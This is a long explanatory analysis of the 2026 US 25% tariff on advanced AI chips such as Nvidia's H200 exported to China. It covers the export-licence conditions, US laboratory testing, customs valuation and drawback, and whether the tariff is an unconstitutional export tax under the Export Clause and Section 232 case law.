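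The rule does not mention the tariff, and the main text of the proclamation does not mention export licences, but Nvidia describes a link between them in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to 25 January 2026. Nvidia says its licence requires H200s to be inspected in the United States before shipment, so any H200 sold under the licence will be subject to the 25% tariff when it enters the country.

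### What the seller must show

For chips below the rule's performance ceilings, BIS and other agencies decide applications case by case. The seller must certify that it meets a list of conditions, or commit to doing so before export. Otherwise, the presumption of denial applies again.

Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay US orders for any of its advanced chips, not just the model going to China. It must also certify that the exports will not divert capacity at foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, from similar or better chips for American users.

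Nvidia could find this hard to certify for newly made H200s, because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell with closely related processes. In its report for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) told investors that its supply was constrained as it prepared to ship both Blackwell and Rubin chips. The BIS rule has no formula for deciding when an H200 takes the place of a newer chip. Finished H200s in storage are easier to certify, and Nvidia had more of them than it could sell. It took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments in the first half of its financial year.

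The volume cap limits a seller's shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped for use in the United States, counted from the product's first US shipment to the date of the application. The rule's preamble states the cap in units and the regulation states it in total processing performance, but the two are equivalent for a single model. A company that had delivered 400,000 units of a chip to American customers could send up to 200,000 to China, and would have to sell more of an ageing model in the United States to raise that limit.

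The seller must confirm that the Chinese customer is not buying the chips for military or intelligence use, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also confirm that organisations barred from receiving the chips will not use them remotely. Otherwise, a Chinese cloud company could keep the chips in its own building and rent their computing power to the army.

The seller obtains the buyer's procedures for screening customers and gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of intended remote users from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not share the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) of a model trained on the chips with users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. The seller also describes the physical security at the buyer's site.

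Much of this information has to come from the buyer. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, using whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule does not set up inspections of data centres in China.

### The test in the United States

The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the seller stated in its application. It checks their total processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connection to other chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. No company from China or another country under a US arms embargo may control it.

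The laboratory chooses which chips to sample from each batch, so the seller cannot pick favourable ones. Before each export, the seller must send BIS the laboratory's certificate. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Sellers who use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

BIS explains in the rule why the laboratory should be independent, but not why it should be in the United States. A laboratory in Taiwan could take the same measurements, and Nvidia already publishes most of them. BIS may find an American laboratory easier to supervise. The requirement also lets the United States apply the tariff to the chips, in line with the White House's plan of December 2025. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes collecting the tariff as the purpose of routing the chips through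 the United States.

The White House had called the chips' stop in the United States a security review, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release that the test verifies the product's "performance and security". However, the regulation requires the laboratory to confirm only technical capabilities. It does not require a search for tampering or hidden functions, and its security conditions apply to the buyer.

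### One chip's journey

Suppose a Chinese internet company orders an H200 SXM module. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, and contractors package it with memory and mount it on the module. Nvidia counts unsold H200s as its inventory, so it probably owns the module at this stage. Nvidia applies for an export licence that names the customer. The US government granted Nvidia such a licence in February 2026, for small quantities and specific Chinese buyers.

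The module then flies to the United States, where the importer of record, the company legally responsible for the customs declaration, reports it under the code for the 25% duty. Customs can release the goods before the importer deposits the duty, which is normally due within ten working days, or monthly if the importer has arranged that. The importer owes the duty even if the chip has not passed its test or the Chinese customer has not paid. Nvidia could use another company as importer, but its statements about the cost imply that Nvidia ultimately pays the duty.

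After the laboratory issues its certificate, the seller files it with BIS and ships the module to China. The sales contract sets when ownership passes to the customer, which could be at an American airport or on delivery in China. This transfer does not change the US duty. The customer pays Nvidia the agreed price and owes any Chinese import taxes.

This order of events puts the seller at risk if Beijing blocks the chips after they reach the United States. In 2026 Nvidia wrote in its annual report that it did not know whether China would allow any H200 imports, and in its July-quarter report that Chinese government restrictions had kept it from selling all the chips it had licences to sell. A cautious seller would wait for a firm order and some sign of Chinese approval before bringing a shipment into the United States.

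### Why the duty can be less than 25% of the sale

Trump announced a 25% share of sales, but the tariff takes 25% of the customs value. The two amounts are equal only if the importer declares the price that the Chinese customer pays:

**Duty as a share of the sale = 25% × customs value ÷ sale price**

Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in a single quarter. The chips belonged to Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H200. If all of them were covered H200s, the duty would depend on the customs value as follows:

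| Customs value as a share of the sale price | Customs value | Duty | Duty as a share of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.4 billion | $600 million | 25% |
| 75% | $1.8 billion | $450 million | 18.75% |
| 50% | $1.2 billion | $300 million | 12.5% |
| 25% | $0.6 billion | $150 million | 6.25% |

The lower rows are possible because US customs law normally starts from the price paid for goods in a sale for export to the United States. Nvidia's sale to a Chinese customer is arguably a sale for export to China. If Nvidia buys finished modules from a manufacturer in Taiwan and imports them itself, the relevant price may be what it pays the manufacturer.

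The importer would have to include in the customs value any parts that Nvidia supplied to the manufacturer free or at a discount, and design work done outside the United States, but not design work done inside the country. For a chip designed largely in California, the customs value could therefore leave out much of what the Chinese customer is paying for. If Nvidia instead bought the modules from its own foreign subsidiary, it would have to show that the relationship had not influenced the price.

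The bottom row is close to Nvidia's average costs across all products. In the quarter to 26 July, its cost of revenue was 25% of revenue. The H200's costs may differ from that average, and customs value follows different rules from company accounts. Importers do not normally publish the values they declare, so outsiders cannot tell which row is most accurate.

### Why the proclamation denies a refund

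Under ordinary customs law, a company can usually recover 99% of the duty on imported goods if it exports them unused within five years, through a procedure called drawback. Testing does not count as use, so drawback would ordinarily cover an H200 that was imported for testing and then exported to China.

Clause 6 of the proclamation, as printed in the Federal Register, makes drawback, the refund of duty on imported goods that are later exported, unavailable for the new duty. On $600 million of duty, drawback would have returned $594 million and left the government with $6 million. The clause contains no reason for the rule, but the purpose may have been to protect revenue. The exemptions already remove the duty from most chips that stay in the United States, so refunding it on chips that leave would have removed most of the remaining revenue.

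Trump's tariffs on steel and aluminium also deny drawback, so the clause may have started as standard wording. It has a much larger effect here because most imported steel stays in the United States, whereas the chips most likely to incur this duty enter only for testing.

### Possible ways around the duty

**Foreign-trade zones** are sites in the United States where companies can store, test and process foreign goods without paying duty until the goods enter the American market. Companies normally pay no duty on goods that leave a zone for another country.

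The proclamation requires covered chips to enter a foreign-trade zone in "privileged foreign status", which fixes their tariff classification on arrival. Without this rule, a company could build H200s into a computer inside the zone and then bring the computer into the American market under a tariff number not listed in the annex. The duty still arises only when goods enter the country "for consumption", so the proclamation alone would not tax a chip that went from a zone to China.

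The export rule closes this gap by requiring the test to take place in "the customs territory of the United States". Customs law treats foreign-trade zones as outside that territory, so testing in a laboratory inside a zone would not meet the condition. The rule's preamble refers only to testing "in the United States", which a laboratory in a zone could arguably have satisfied.

Chapter 98 of the tariff schedule allows temporary importation under bond, which lets companies bring in certain goods duty-free if they promise to export them, normally within a year. One category covers articles intended solely for testing, experiments or review. The proclamation's annex keeps Chapter 98 available on its usual terms. The January message from U.S. Customs and Border Protection repeats this but doesn't mention temporary importation.

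A seller could argue that H200s on their way to China fit this category. CBP could reply that the laboratory may test only a sample, so most of the shipment is not there solely for testing. It could also reply that the provision excludes goods imported for sale, and Nvidia is importing these chips to sell them. The seller might respond that the exclusion concerns sales inside the United States. If CBP accepted the seller's argument, the seller would owe no duty, but it would generally have to post a bond for twice the duty otherwise owed. For the $600 million in the top row of the table, the bond would be $1.2 billion.

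Importers can also keep goods in a bonded warehouse, which is inside US customs territory, unlike a foreign-trade zone. They owe duty only if they withdraw the goods for the American market. The proclamation taxes goods withdrawn "for consumption" and does not mention goods withdrawn for export. A seller would still need CBP's permission for a laboratory to take and test samples, and the January message does not cover such testing.

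Nvidia describes the tariff in its filings as a direct result of the inspection, so it does not seem to be counting on either the bond or the warehouse to avoid the duty. BIS could also use its discretion to refuse a licence to a seller that planned to avoid it. But refusing on that ground would make paying the duty a condition of exporting, which would again raise the constitutional objection to an export tax.

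A chip made entirely in the United States would not be an import, so its manufacturer could have it tested and send it to China under a BIS licence without paying the duty. This would fit the proclamation's stated aim of encouraging domestic production, but the government would lose its share of the sale.

The H200 comes from Taiwan, so for now this case is hypothetical. Nvidia describes its supply chain as mainly concentrated in Asia, though expanding into the United States and Latin America. Making only the silicon in America would not avoid the duty, because a processor made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan would return as an imported finished module. The importer might be able to deduct the value of the American parts under another Chapter 98 provision.

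The tariff also does not apply to H200s that entered the United States before 15 January 2026. Their owners could seek a licence to export them to China without having to import them again. The supply of such chips is limited, and most are presumably in use in data centres.

### Who bears the cost

A seller can sometimes recover a tariff by raising its prices, but Nvidia wrote in its July-quarter report that it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff to our customers" and did not expect to do so on future sales to China. It also told investors that its prices generally do not follow short-term changes in its costs.

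The cost therefore falls on Nvidia's profits. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 26 April counts tariffs as a cost of revenue, along with manufacturing and shipping. At the company's average margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 and leaves a gross profit of $75. The 25% duty would reduce that profit to $50 if the customs value equalled the sale price, or to $68.75 if it equalled the $25 cost.

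Nvidia would still profit from a sale after paying the higher duty, which helps explain why it was willing to pay. It also had another reason: it had already taken the $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200s and purchase commitments, so any surplus chip it could sell in China recovered some of that loss, even after the duty.

Nvidia's statement does not prove that Chinese customers bore none of the cost. Without the tariff, Nvidia might have offered them a lower price, and its accounts cannot show what that price would have been. But Nvidia was in a weak position to charge more, because its customers could turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, and their own government was discouraging them from buying American chips.

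There is less evidence about AMD. Lisa Su said in December 2025 that the company was ready to pay the earlier 15% share, but she did not say whether customers would pay more. AMD would have less room than Nvidia to absorb a 25% duty, because its gross margin in 2025 was about half of revenue. If an MI325X earned that margin and its customs value equalled its sale price, the duty would take half of AMD's gross profit on the chip, compared with a third of Nvidia's gross profit on a chip that earned its average margin.

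## Why an import tariff and not an export fee?

The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, and a 2018 law forbids it to charge for export licences. Both rules put the 15% share that Trump sought in August 2025 at legal risk. An import duty avoids both, at least formally. A fee on each licensed sale would have been simpler than flying chips from Taiwan to an American laboratory so that they incur the duty. It would also have applied to the full sale price, whereas the duty applies to the customs value, which may be much lower.

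### The Export Clause

The Export Clause of the Constitution (Article I, section 9, clause 5) provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any ..." It dates from the convention of 1787, where Southern states that depended on exporting crops such as tobacco and rice feared that a Northern majority in Congress would tax those exports. The clause limits Congress as well as the president, so no statute can authorise an export tax.

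The Supreme Court has applied the clause to taxes on more than the exported goods themselves, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. The Court struck down a tax on bills of lading, the documents carriers issue for cargo, because every export shipment needs one. In 1915 it also rejected a tax on marine insurance for exports.

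In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the government asked the Court to abandon that 1915 ruling. IBM had bought insurance from foreign insurers for goods it shipped to its subsidiaries abroad, and the government charged a 4% tax on the premiums. The government argued that the clause should allow the tax because it applied to foreign insurance generally and did not single out exports. The Court disagreed by six votes to two, holding that the clause forbids even a general tax if it falls on goods in the course of export.

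Exporters still pay some taxes. In 1918 the Court upheld the income tax on a company whose main business was exporting, because the tax fell on its whole net income. The government may therefore tax Nvidia's profits from China as it taxes any other company's profits. The 15% share was different because it applied only to revenue from licensed exports.

The government may also charge exporters for a service, and *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) distinguished such a charge from a tax. The government had been charging shippers 0.125% of their cargo's value to maintain American harbours, and it defended the charge on exports as a user fee. The Court unanimously held that it was a tax, because a cargo's value does not reliably indicate how much the shipper uses the harbour.

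The Court contrasted the harbour charge with one it had upheld in *Pace v. Burgess* (1876). In that case, tobacco exporters had to buy a stamp for each package to show that it was exempt from the domestic tobacco tax. The stamp cost the same whatever the package's size or value, and the money paid for measures against fraud.

The 15% share looks more like the harbour charge than the tobacco stamp. It rose with the value of the sale, but a licence for more expensive chips doesn't take BIS more work to review. *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) makes this argument, citing a federal appeals court's ruling against a charge on crude oil exports. A fee that matched the cost of reviewing licences would have raised little. BIS's whole budget was roughly $200 million in 2025, while 15% of Nvidia's reported licensed sales to China in one quarter of 2026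 ($2.4 billion) would be $360 million.

The 15% share had one possible constitutional defence. H20s could go from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, so the government could argue that nobody had exported them "from any State". Dong writes that some cases support this reading and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question. Routing the H200 through the United States gives up that defence. If officials had worried only about the Export Clause, they might have preferred to keep the chips out of the country.

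### The ban on licence fees

The other obstacle is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues export licences. The Act forbids any fee "in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a licence application (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)).

The ban in section 4815(c) applies wherever the chips are shipped from, and it covers even fees that only recover the government's costs, so BIS could not charge the equivalent of the tobacco stamp. TechTarget pointed out in August 2025 that the United States allows fees for permitting. The Constitution does allow them, but this statute prohibits them for export licences.

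A defender of the 15% share could reply that the companies would owe it on their sales, after BIS had finished considering their applications. One BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not list the payment as a condition. But the ban's phrase "in connection with" is broad, and Trump had presented the payment as his price for granting the licences, saying he wanted Jensen Huang to "pay us as a country something". Several former officials interviewed by Export Compliance Daily cited the ban as a problem for the deal. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban.

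Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the administration what legal authority it had to make revenue sharing a condition of export licences. According to Tom's Hardware, the White House said in August that officials were still working out the deal's legality and mechanics.

### Could the companies simply agree to pay?

One defence of the 15% share was that Nvidia and AMD had accepted it. The government has wide discretion over export licences and no company has a right to one, so a payment a company offers in return for one is arguably a bargain and not a tax. The government avoided the word "tax", as Tax Notes observed in a podcast on the deal, although the payment worked like one.

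Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, rejected this defence. On a blog hosted by Reason (2025), he wrote that the arrangement was probably unconstitutional and set a dangerous precedent for taxes imposed by the president alone. In an article for the Cato Institute, he argued that an agreement cannot make an unconstitutional tax lawful, because otherwise the government could demand extra taxes in exchange for protecting people from criminals or foreign attack.

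The defence also has a practical weakness. The government had no way to collect if Nvidia could refuse to pay and keep its licences. But if Nvidia would lose them by refusing, the payment was compulsory, and the constitutional and statutory objections applied in full.

Nvidia refused to pay a fee on its H20 exports. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath to two House committees on 2 December 2026 (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026). He described the company's response as "we're not going to do that because there's no regulation, no statute" (Gooding, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, 2026), and cited both the ban on licence fees and the Constitution. He also confirmed that Nvidia had paid nothing on the H20s it shipped, which had been unclear from its public filings.

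Nvidia had been more cautious in public. Besides noting the lack of a regulation and the risk of litigation, it warned in an August 2025 filing quoted by Gordon that a request for a share of revenue could raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

A regulation would have made the payment compulsory, but the Commerce Department would have needed a law authorizing it. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the law on export licences forbids the fee. Dong adds that the Supreme Court has distinguished fees an agency charges for a specific service from charges that raise general revenue, which need clear authority from Congress.

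### How an import duty answers these objections

An import tariff gives the government a reply to each objection:

| Objection to the 15% share | Reply available with the 25% tariff |
|---|---|
| The Constitution forbids taxes on exports | The importer owes the duty when the chips arrive, and the Constitution allows import duties |
| The law forbids fees for export licences | CBP charges the duty under a different law, whether or not BIS grants a licence |
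| Congress did not authorise the charge | Section 232 lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security |
| The government has no procedure for collecting it | CBP already collects duties through customs declarations |

The harbour charge's legality depends on the direction of trade. Since the 1998 ruling that it is unconstitutional on exports, the government can no longer collect it on them, but CBP still collects 0.125% on imports.

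Section 232 also gave the president firmer authority than his emergency powers did. The Supreme Court had accepted since 1976 that it allows him to charge fees on imports. Trump could have imposed a chip tariff under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act without waiting for an investigation, as he had done with the reciprocal tariffs. But the Court was already considering whether that law allowed tariffs. In February 2026 it ruled that the law did not, and contrasted it with Section 232, which it said does authorise duties.

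The reply on licence fees depends on treating BIS's licensing and customs' collection of the duty as separate. BIS's January rule does not mention the 25%, and an importer owes the duty even if it never applies for a licence. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may be a way to collect the 25% without breaking the ban on fees. Dong is more critical, arguing that the government has moved collection from BIS to customs but the payment is still the price of access to a licence.

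The tariff's simplest advantage is that it is easier to collect. Officials would have had to define which revenue counted toward the 15% revenue share, set a payment date and find an auditor. Customs law had already settled all three for the tariff.

The first two replies work only if the chip's arrival and its departure count as separate events. A court might treat them as one transaction.

### What officials said about the choice

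Officials explained how the charge would work but said much less about why it would be an import tariff. The White House official who told Reuters about the import tax in December 2025 did not say the reason was to avoid an export tax.

The official documents of January 2026 cite national security. The proclamation concerns US dependence on foreign chips. The White House fact sheet also cites threats to national security, according to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), which announces the licensing rule, attributes the rule to Trump's December decision to allow H200 sales "to strengthen national security". That is a reason for permitting exports, but it does not explain a tax on imports.

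Trump was more direct about the money. In remarks quoted by Dong, he said the government was allowing the H200 exports but "the United States is getting 25 percent of the chips", measured by dollar value. He was describing a share of sales to China, as in the August deal, and did not mention American dependence on foreign supply.

Nvidia has not publicly addressed the form of the charge. In December 2025 it said that offering the H200 to vetted customers "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America", TechInformed reported. Privately, Huang told Trump that a 25% fee would make the sales unviable, according to Teter's testimony in AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). He may have been bargaining, since the sales would still be profitable after the duty at Nvidia's average margin.

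Teter also said that Trump was "casting around" for a rate and asked what would happen if he added a fee of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%. This suggests that Trump judged the rate by its effect on Nvidia's business, not by whether it would reduce a dangerous dependence on imports. But 25% was not unusual for Section 232, under which Trump had also set 25% tariffs on cars and trucks.

### What others infer

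The most direct evidence that officials wanted to avoid an export tax comes from anonymous sources. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were weighing legal structures that would not look like an export tax, according to Asianet Newsable. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report whose sources said that sending the chips through the United States would let the government classify the charge as an import tariff. These accounts may rest on the same sources, but they predate the proclamation, so they are not just later readings of its text.

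Others reached the same conclusion from the design. *Reason* (2026) wrote in January that taxing chips on import before they went abroad appeared to be "a constitutional workaround". Gibson Dunn observed that the tariff and the licensing rule seemed designed to cover the same chips. Fritz (2026), in *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax*, agreed that the combination got around the Constitution, but thought it unclear whether officials had planned it as a whole or arrived at it gradually. The White House's December 2025 plan makes the gradual explanation less likely, because it already combined the US inspection with an import tax.

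Members of Congress have made stronger accusations. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) on 12 November, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal accused the administration of trying to "mask an unconstitutional export tax as a national security tariff action". After Teter's interview, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter had considered the government's share of H20 sales illegal. Meeks also called the H200 arrangement a workaround, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026).

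Teter's published testimony supports the first part of Meeks's account by showing that Nvidia raised both legal objections to the 15% share and refused to pay. The passages Gooding quotes do not show that Nvidia's refusal led officials to choose a tariff, although the order of events fits that explanation.

Drafts of the Commerce Department's Section 232 report could show whether the department recommended a narrow tariff on AI chips before Trump announced his 25% share on 8 December, or added the recommendation in the two weeks afterwards. Wyden and Neal, the senior Democrats on the two committees that write tax law, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to preserve all records on the investigation, the resulting tariffs and Nvidia's licences.

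### Other explanations

The White House said the chips would come to the United States for a security review, but an inspection does not require a tariff. The proclamation exempts seven uses, and Trump could have added an eighth exemption for chips that enter only because the government wants to test them.

A desire for more dependable revenue is a better explanation, and it is compatible with the legal one. Nvidia could ignore an "expectation" that it would share its revenue, but an importer cannot ignore a customs bill. Revenue from the duty is still not steady, because it depends on sales of two ageing chips, and either Washington or Beijing can stop those sales. Even the original deal would have raised little by federal standards. The Tax Policy Center cited a Wall Street estimate of about $2 billion for the 15% share and expected taxes on exports to a single country to raise less than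 Trump hoped as companies found ways around them.

The tariff might also encourage companies to make or process chips in the United States. Fritz considers this a real but secondary motive. No American factory made the H200 or the MI325X, so the tariff had no domestic production of them to protect, and building a new factory takes far longer than a chip generation lasts.

Finally, the narrow tariff may have been a first step towards the wider ones planned for the second phase. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that, according to the fact sheet, Trump might announce those "in the near future". The Section 232 investigation began four months before the 15% deal, so officials had wider plans for chip tariffs before they needed a way to tax sales to China. Those plans explain why a legal basis was available in January, but not why the first tariff fitted two chips that Nvidia and AMD wanted to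 sell to China, or why it exempted almost every American buyer.

The method could be useful beyond chips. Fritz suggests that the government could require a company to test a foreign-made drug in an American laboratory before selling it to a third country, then charge a tariff when the drug arrived for testing. He presents this as a possible consequence of the chip tariff and offers no evidence that officials had it in mind.

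## Could a court strike the tariff down?

A court could find the tariff unconstitutional when it applies to chips that are then exported to China, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Challengers would find it harder to show that Trump exceeded his powers under Section 232, since courts have let presidents use that law broadly for fifty years. As of early December 2026, no importer appears to have sued over the tariff, so no judge has considered either claim.

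### Is it an export tax in substance?

A challenger would argue that bringing the chips into the United States is only a step in a sale from Taiwan to China. BIS requires the seller to take that step. The duty applies to those chips but exempts nearly all identical chips that stay in the country, and the importer gets no refund when the taxed chips leave.

The government would reply that the importer owes the duty when the chips arrive, wherever they go next. A bank that imports H200s for its own small data centre may also owe it, even though its chips never leave the United States.

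Older Supreme Court cases support both sides. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), a dispute over tobacco stamps, the Court wrote that the Export Clause forbids duties on goods "because of their exportation or intended exportation". But in *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), it upheld a manufacturing tax on cheese that the maker had contracted to sell abroad. The Court reasoned that exporters must still pay the ordinary taxes that fall on all similar goods.

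The chip tariff fits the *Cornell* reasoning badly. An H200 bound for Shanghai incurs the duty, while an identical H200 bound for a large data centre in Virginia does not. The government would have to persuade a judge that this difference depends on what the chip contributes to American industry rather than on its export.

Courts also ask whether the goods had begun their journey abroad when the tax came due. In *Kosydar v. National Cash Register* (1974), Ohio taxed cash registers that a company had built for particular foreign buyers and stored in a warehouse. The Supreme Court allowed the tax because the machines had not yet begun that journey, no matter how certain their export was. The case concerned a separate clause that limits the states, but the government could use the same reasoning here, since a laboratory still has to test H200s that have just landed, and BIS must have the certificate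 before the chips can leave.

A challenger would point to *A. G. Spalding & Bros. v. Edwards* (1923), in which the Court struck down a sales tax on baseball equipment that the seller had handed to a shipping company for a buyer in Venezuela. Nvidia's licence covers specific Chinese buyers, so its chips may have a foreign customer before they reach the United States.

### Are foreign chips "exported from any State"?

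The wording of the Export Clause does not limit it to goods made in the United States. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether the clause protects foreign goods that enter the country only to leave again.

The government could rely on *Swan & Finch Co. v. United States* (1903), a case about drawback, the refund of import duties when goods are exported. The Court defined exporting as separating goods from the mass of things belonging to this country in order to join them to the mass of things belonging to another. An H200 that stops in the US for a test arguably never joins the mass of American goods, so it would be in transit rather than exported from a state.

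That argument would be awkward for the government. BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, so officials would be treating the same shipment as an export for licensing and as mere transit under the Constitution. The government would also find it harder to justify taxing the chips as imports "for consumption" if they never entered the American market.

The challenger has the opposite difficulty, because the more it stresses that the chips make one continuous journey from Taiwan to China, the more they look like goods in transit. It is safer arguing that the chips enter the United States, as the government's own customs forms record, and that the seller then exports them.

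The government has better support from history. In July 1789, Congress passed the first tariff law, which refunded most duties on goods re-exported within a year, but not the duty on rum and most other spirits. Some members of that Congress had helped write the Constitution, and they evidently saw no general right to a refund on re-exported goods.

The Court of International Trade, the federal court in New York that hears most tariff cases, reached a similar conclusion in a more recent case, *Nufarm America's v. United States* (2007). A chemical company had imported goods under bond and exported the product to Canada. North American Free Trade Agreement rules then required it to pay the import duty. The court rejected the company's claim that the duty was an export tax.

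Both precedents involved duties that American buyers also paid. The 1789 duty applied to rum that stayed in the United States as well, and the chemical company's duty was an ordinary import duty. These cases show that the government may refuse to refund a general import duty when the goods are later exported, but they leave open whether it may create a duty, exempt almost everyone who keeps the goods in the country, and then refuse refunds to exporters.

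If a court found the tariff to be an export tax, a national security purpose would not make it constitutional. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, George Clymer of Pennsylvania proposed limiting the Constitution's ban on export taxes to those meant to raise revenue, which would have allowed export taxes that regulated trade. The delegates voted the proposal down.

A ruling for the challenger might still leave most of the proclamation in force. Clause 11, as printed in the Federal Register, preserves the rest of the order if a court invalidates one provision or one application of it. A judge could therefore order refunds on exported chips, which would end the government's share of sales to China, and leave the duty in place for the few domestic buyers who owe it.

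### Does the duty "adjust imports"?

Section 232 lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product so that they no longer threaten national security. A challenger could argue that this duty does little to adjust imports. Most American users are exempt, and sellers bring in the chips bound for China only because BIS requires them to be tested in the United States. If BIS dropped that requirement, those imports would largely disappear even without a tariff.

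Trump anticipated part of this objection in the proclamation. He wrote that the measure would encourage domestic manufacturing, reduce reliance on imports of certain advanced chips and promote research. He also presented the tariff as part of a wider plan. The government could add that the exemptions also adjust imports, because they favour chips that build up American industry.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976). President Eisenhower had used an earlier version of the law to set quotas on imported oil in 1959, and President Nixon replaced them with fees in 1973. President Ford raised the fees in January 1975 and added a charge of $1 a barrel, due to rise to $3 by April. Eight states, ten utility companies and a congressman sued.

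An appeals court agreed with them that "adjust" covered only direct limits such as quotas. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It found that the word "adjust" did not exclude fees, and it read the law's history as showing that Congress meant to allow both fees and duties. It also rejected the argument that Congress had handed over too much of its power, because the president can act only after an official has found a threat to national security.

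The Court also did not object to exemptions. Nixon had exempted some oil imports from the fees, but he planned to phase out those exemptions by 1980. The chip tariff's exemptions have no end date and cover nearly the whole American market.

The best passage for a challenger is at the end of *Algonquin*, where the justices called their holding "limited" and warned that it did not authorise every presidential action with "even a remote impact on imports". A duty that changes the price of exports to China more than the flow of chips into the United States is a plausible example of such an action.

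### Later appeals rulings

Appeals from the trade court go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which has sided with presidents in its main Section 232 cases. It generally intervenes only if the president clearly misread the law, broke an important procedural rule or acted outside the powers Congress gave him. It does not judge whether the tariff is a sensible response to the threat.

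The Federal Circuit's *Transpacific Steel LLC v. US* (2021) concerned Trump's first-term tariff on steel, which he set at 25% in March 2018 and doubled for Turkey that August. The trade court held that the increase came too late, because the law gives the president 90 days after the commerce secretary's report to choose an action and 15 more to carry it out. The court also held that singling out Turkish steel denied importers equal treatment.

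The Federal Circuit reversed on both points, with one judge dissenting. It held that Trump could raise the duty later without a new report because his March order had announced a continuing plan that he might adjust. On equal treatment, it held that the government needed only a rational reason for choosing Turkey. The government would have to meet the same low standard if Nvidia complained that the tariff's technical limits single out its H200.

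In *PrimeSource Building Products, Inc. v. US* (2023), the Federal Circuit went further and upheld Trump's extension of the steel duty to products such as nails, which came almost two years after the original order. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 232 Duties on Steel Derivative Products Upheld*, the court accepted the extension because a surge in imports of those products had undermined the original tariff. It also found no fixed time limit on adjusting a plan the president had adopted on time.

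Challenges to the evidence behind a tariff have also failed. Thompson Hine's *Federal Circuit Dismisses Broad Challenge to Section 232 Tariffs* (2022) describes a case in which steel importers challenged both the Commerce Department's report and Trump's orders. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the whole suit.

A legal challenge to the chip tariff's timing would almost certainly fail, because the Commerce Department and Trump both met their deadlines. If Trump later extended the duty to Blackwell chips without a new investigation, the *PrimeSource* ruling would help him defend the extension.

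In the steel cases, the commerce secretary had found that American mills needed to run at 80% of capacity, and the Federal Circuit relied on that target when it upheld the higher duty on Turkish steel. The chip proclamation has no comparable target, and Trump did not explain how taxing chips bound for China would raise American production. A judge who wanted to find a limit in Section 232 could cite these omissions, though the Federal Circuit's record suggests that most judges would not.

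An importer might find it easier to win a narrower claim, that the president may impose a duty under Section 232 but may not cancel a refund that Congress granted in another law. The drawback law provides that duty on goods exported unused "shall be refunded", and Section 232 does not mention drawback. The government would answer that Section 232 lets the president take whatever action he deems necessary, and would point out that it has refused drawback on steel and aluminium duties since 2018. Judges usually prefer to decide a case on a statute rather than on the Constitution, so this claim could also let them avoid the export tax question.

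### What the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling left in place

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ended the tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The justices held, by six votes to three, that the power to "regulate" imports in an emergency does not include a power to tax them. One reason was that the Act uses the same verb for exports, so if "regulate" included taxing, Congress would have authorised export taxes, which the Constitution forbids.

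The majority distinguished Section 232 from the emergency law. The Court thought it "natural" for Section 232 to authorise duties because the law mentions them. Section 232 also gives the president wide discretion over how to act once an investigation has found a threat. In his dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh listed it among the laws that Trump could use to replace many of the lost tariffs.

Challengers are also likely to quote the ruling's sentence on *Algonquin*, which the government had cited in defence of the emergency tariffs. The majority declined to extend that "limited" holding "any further". The sentence concerned a different law, so it does not narrow Section 232 directly, but it suggests that the justices would resist an argument that *Algonquin* permits any charge with some connection to imports.

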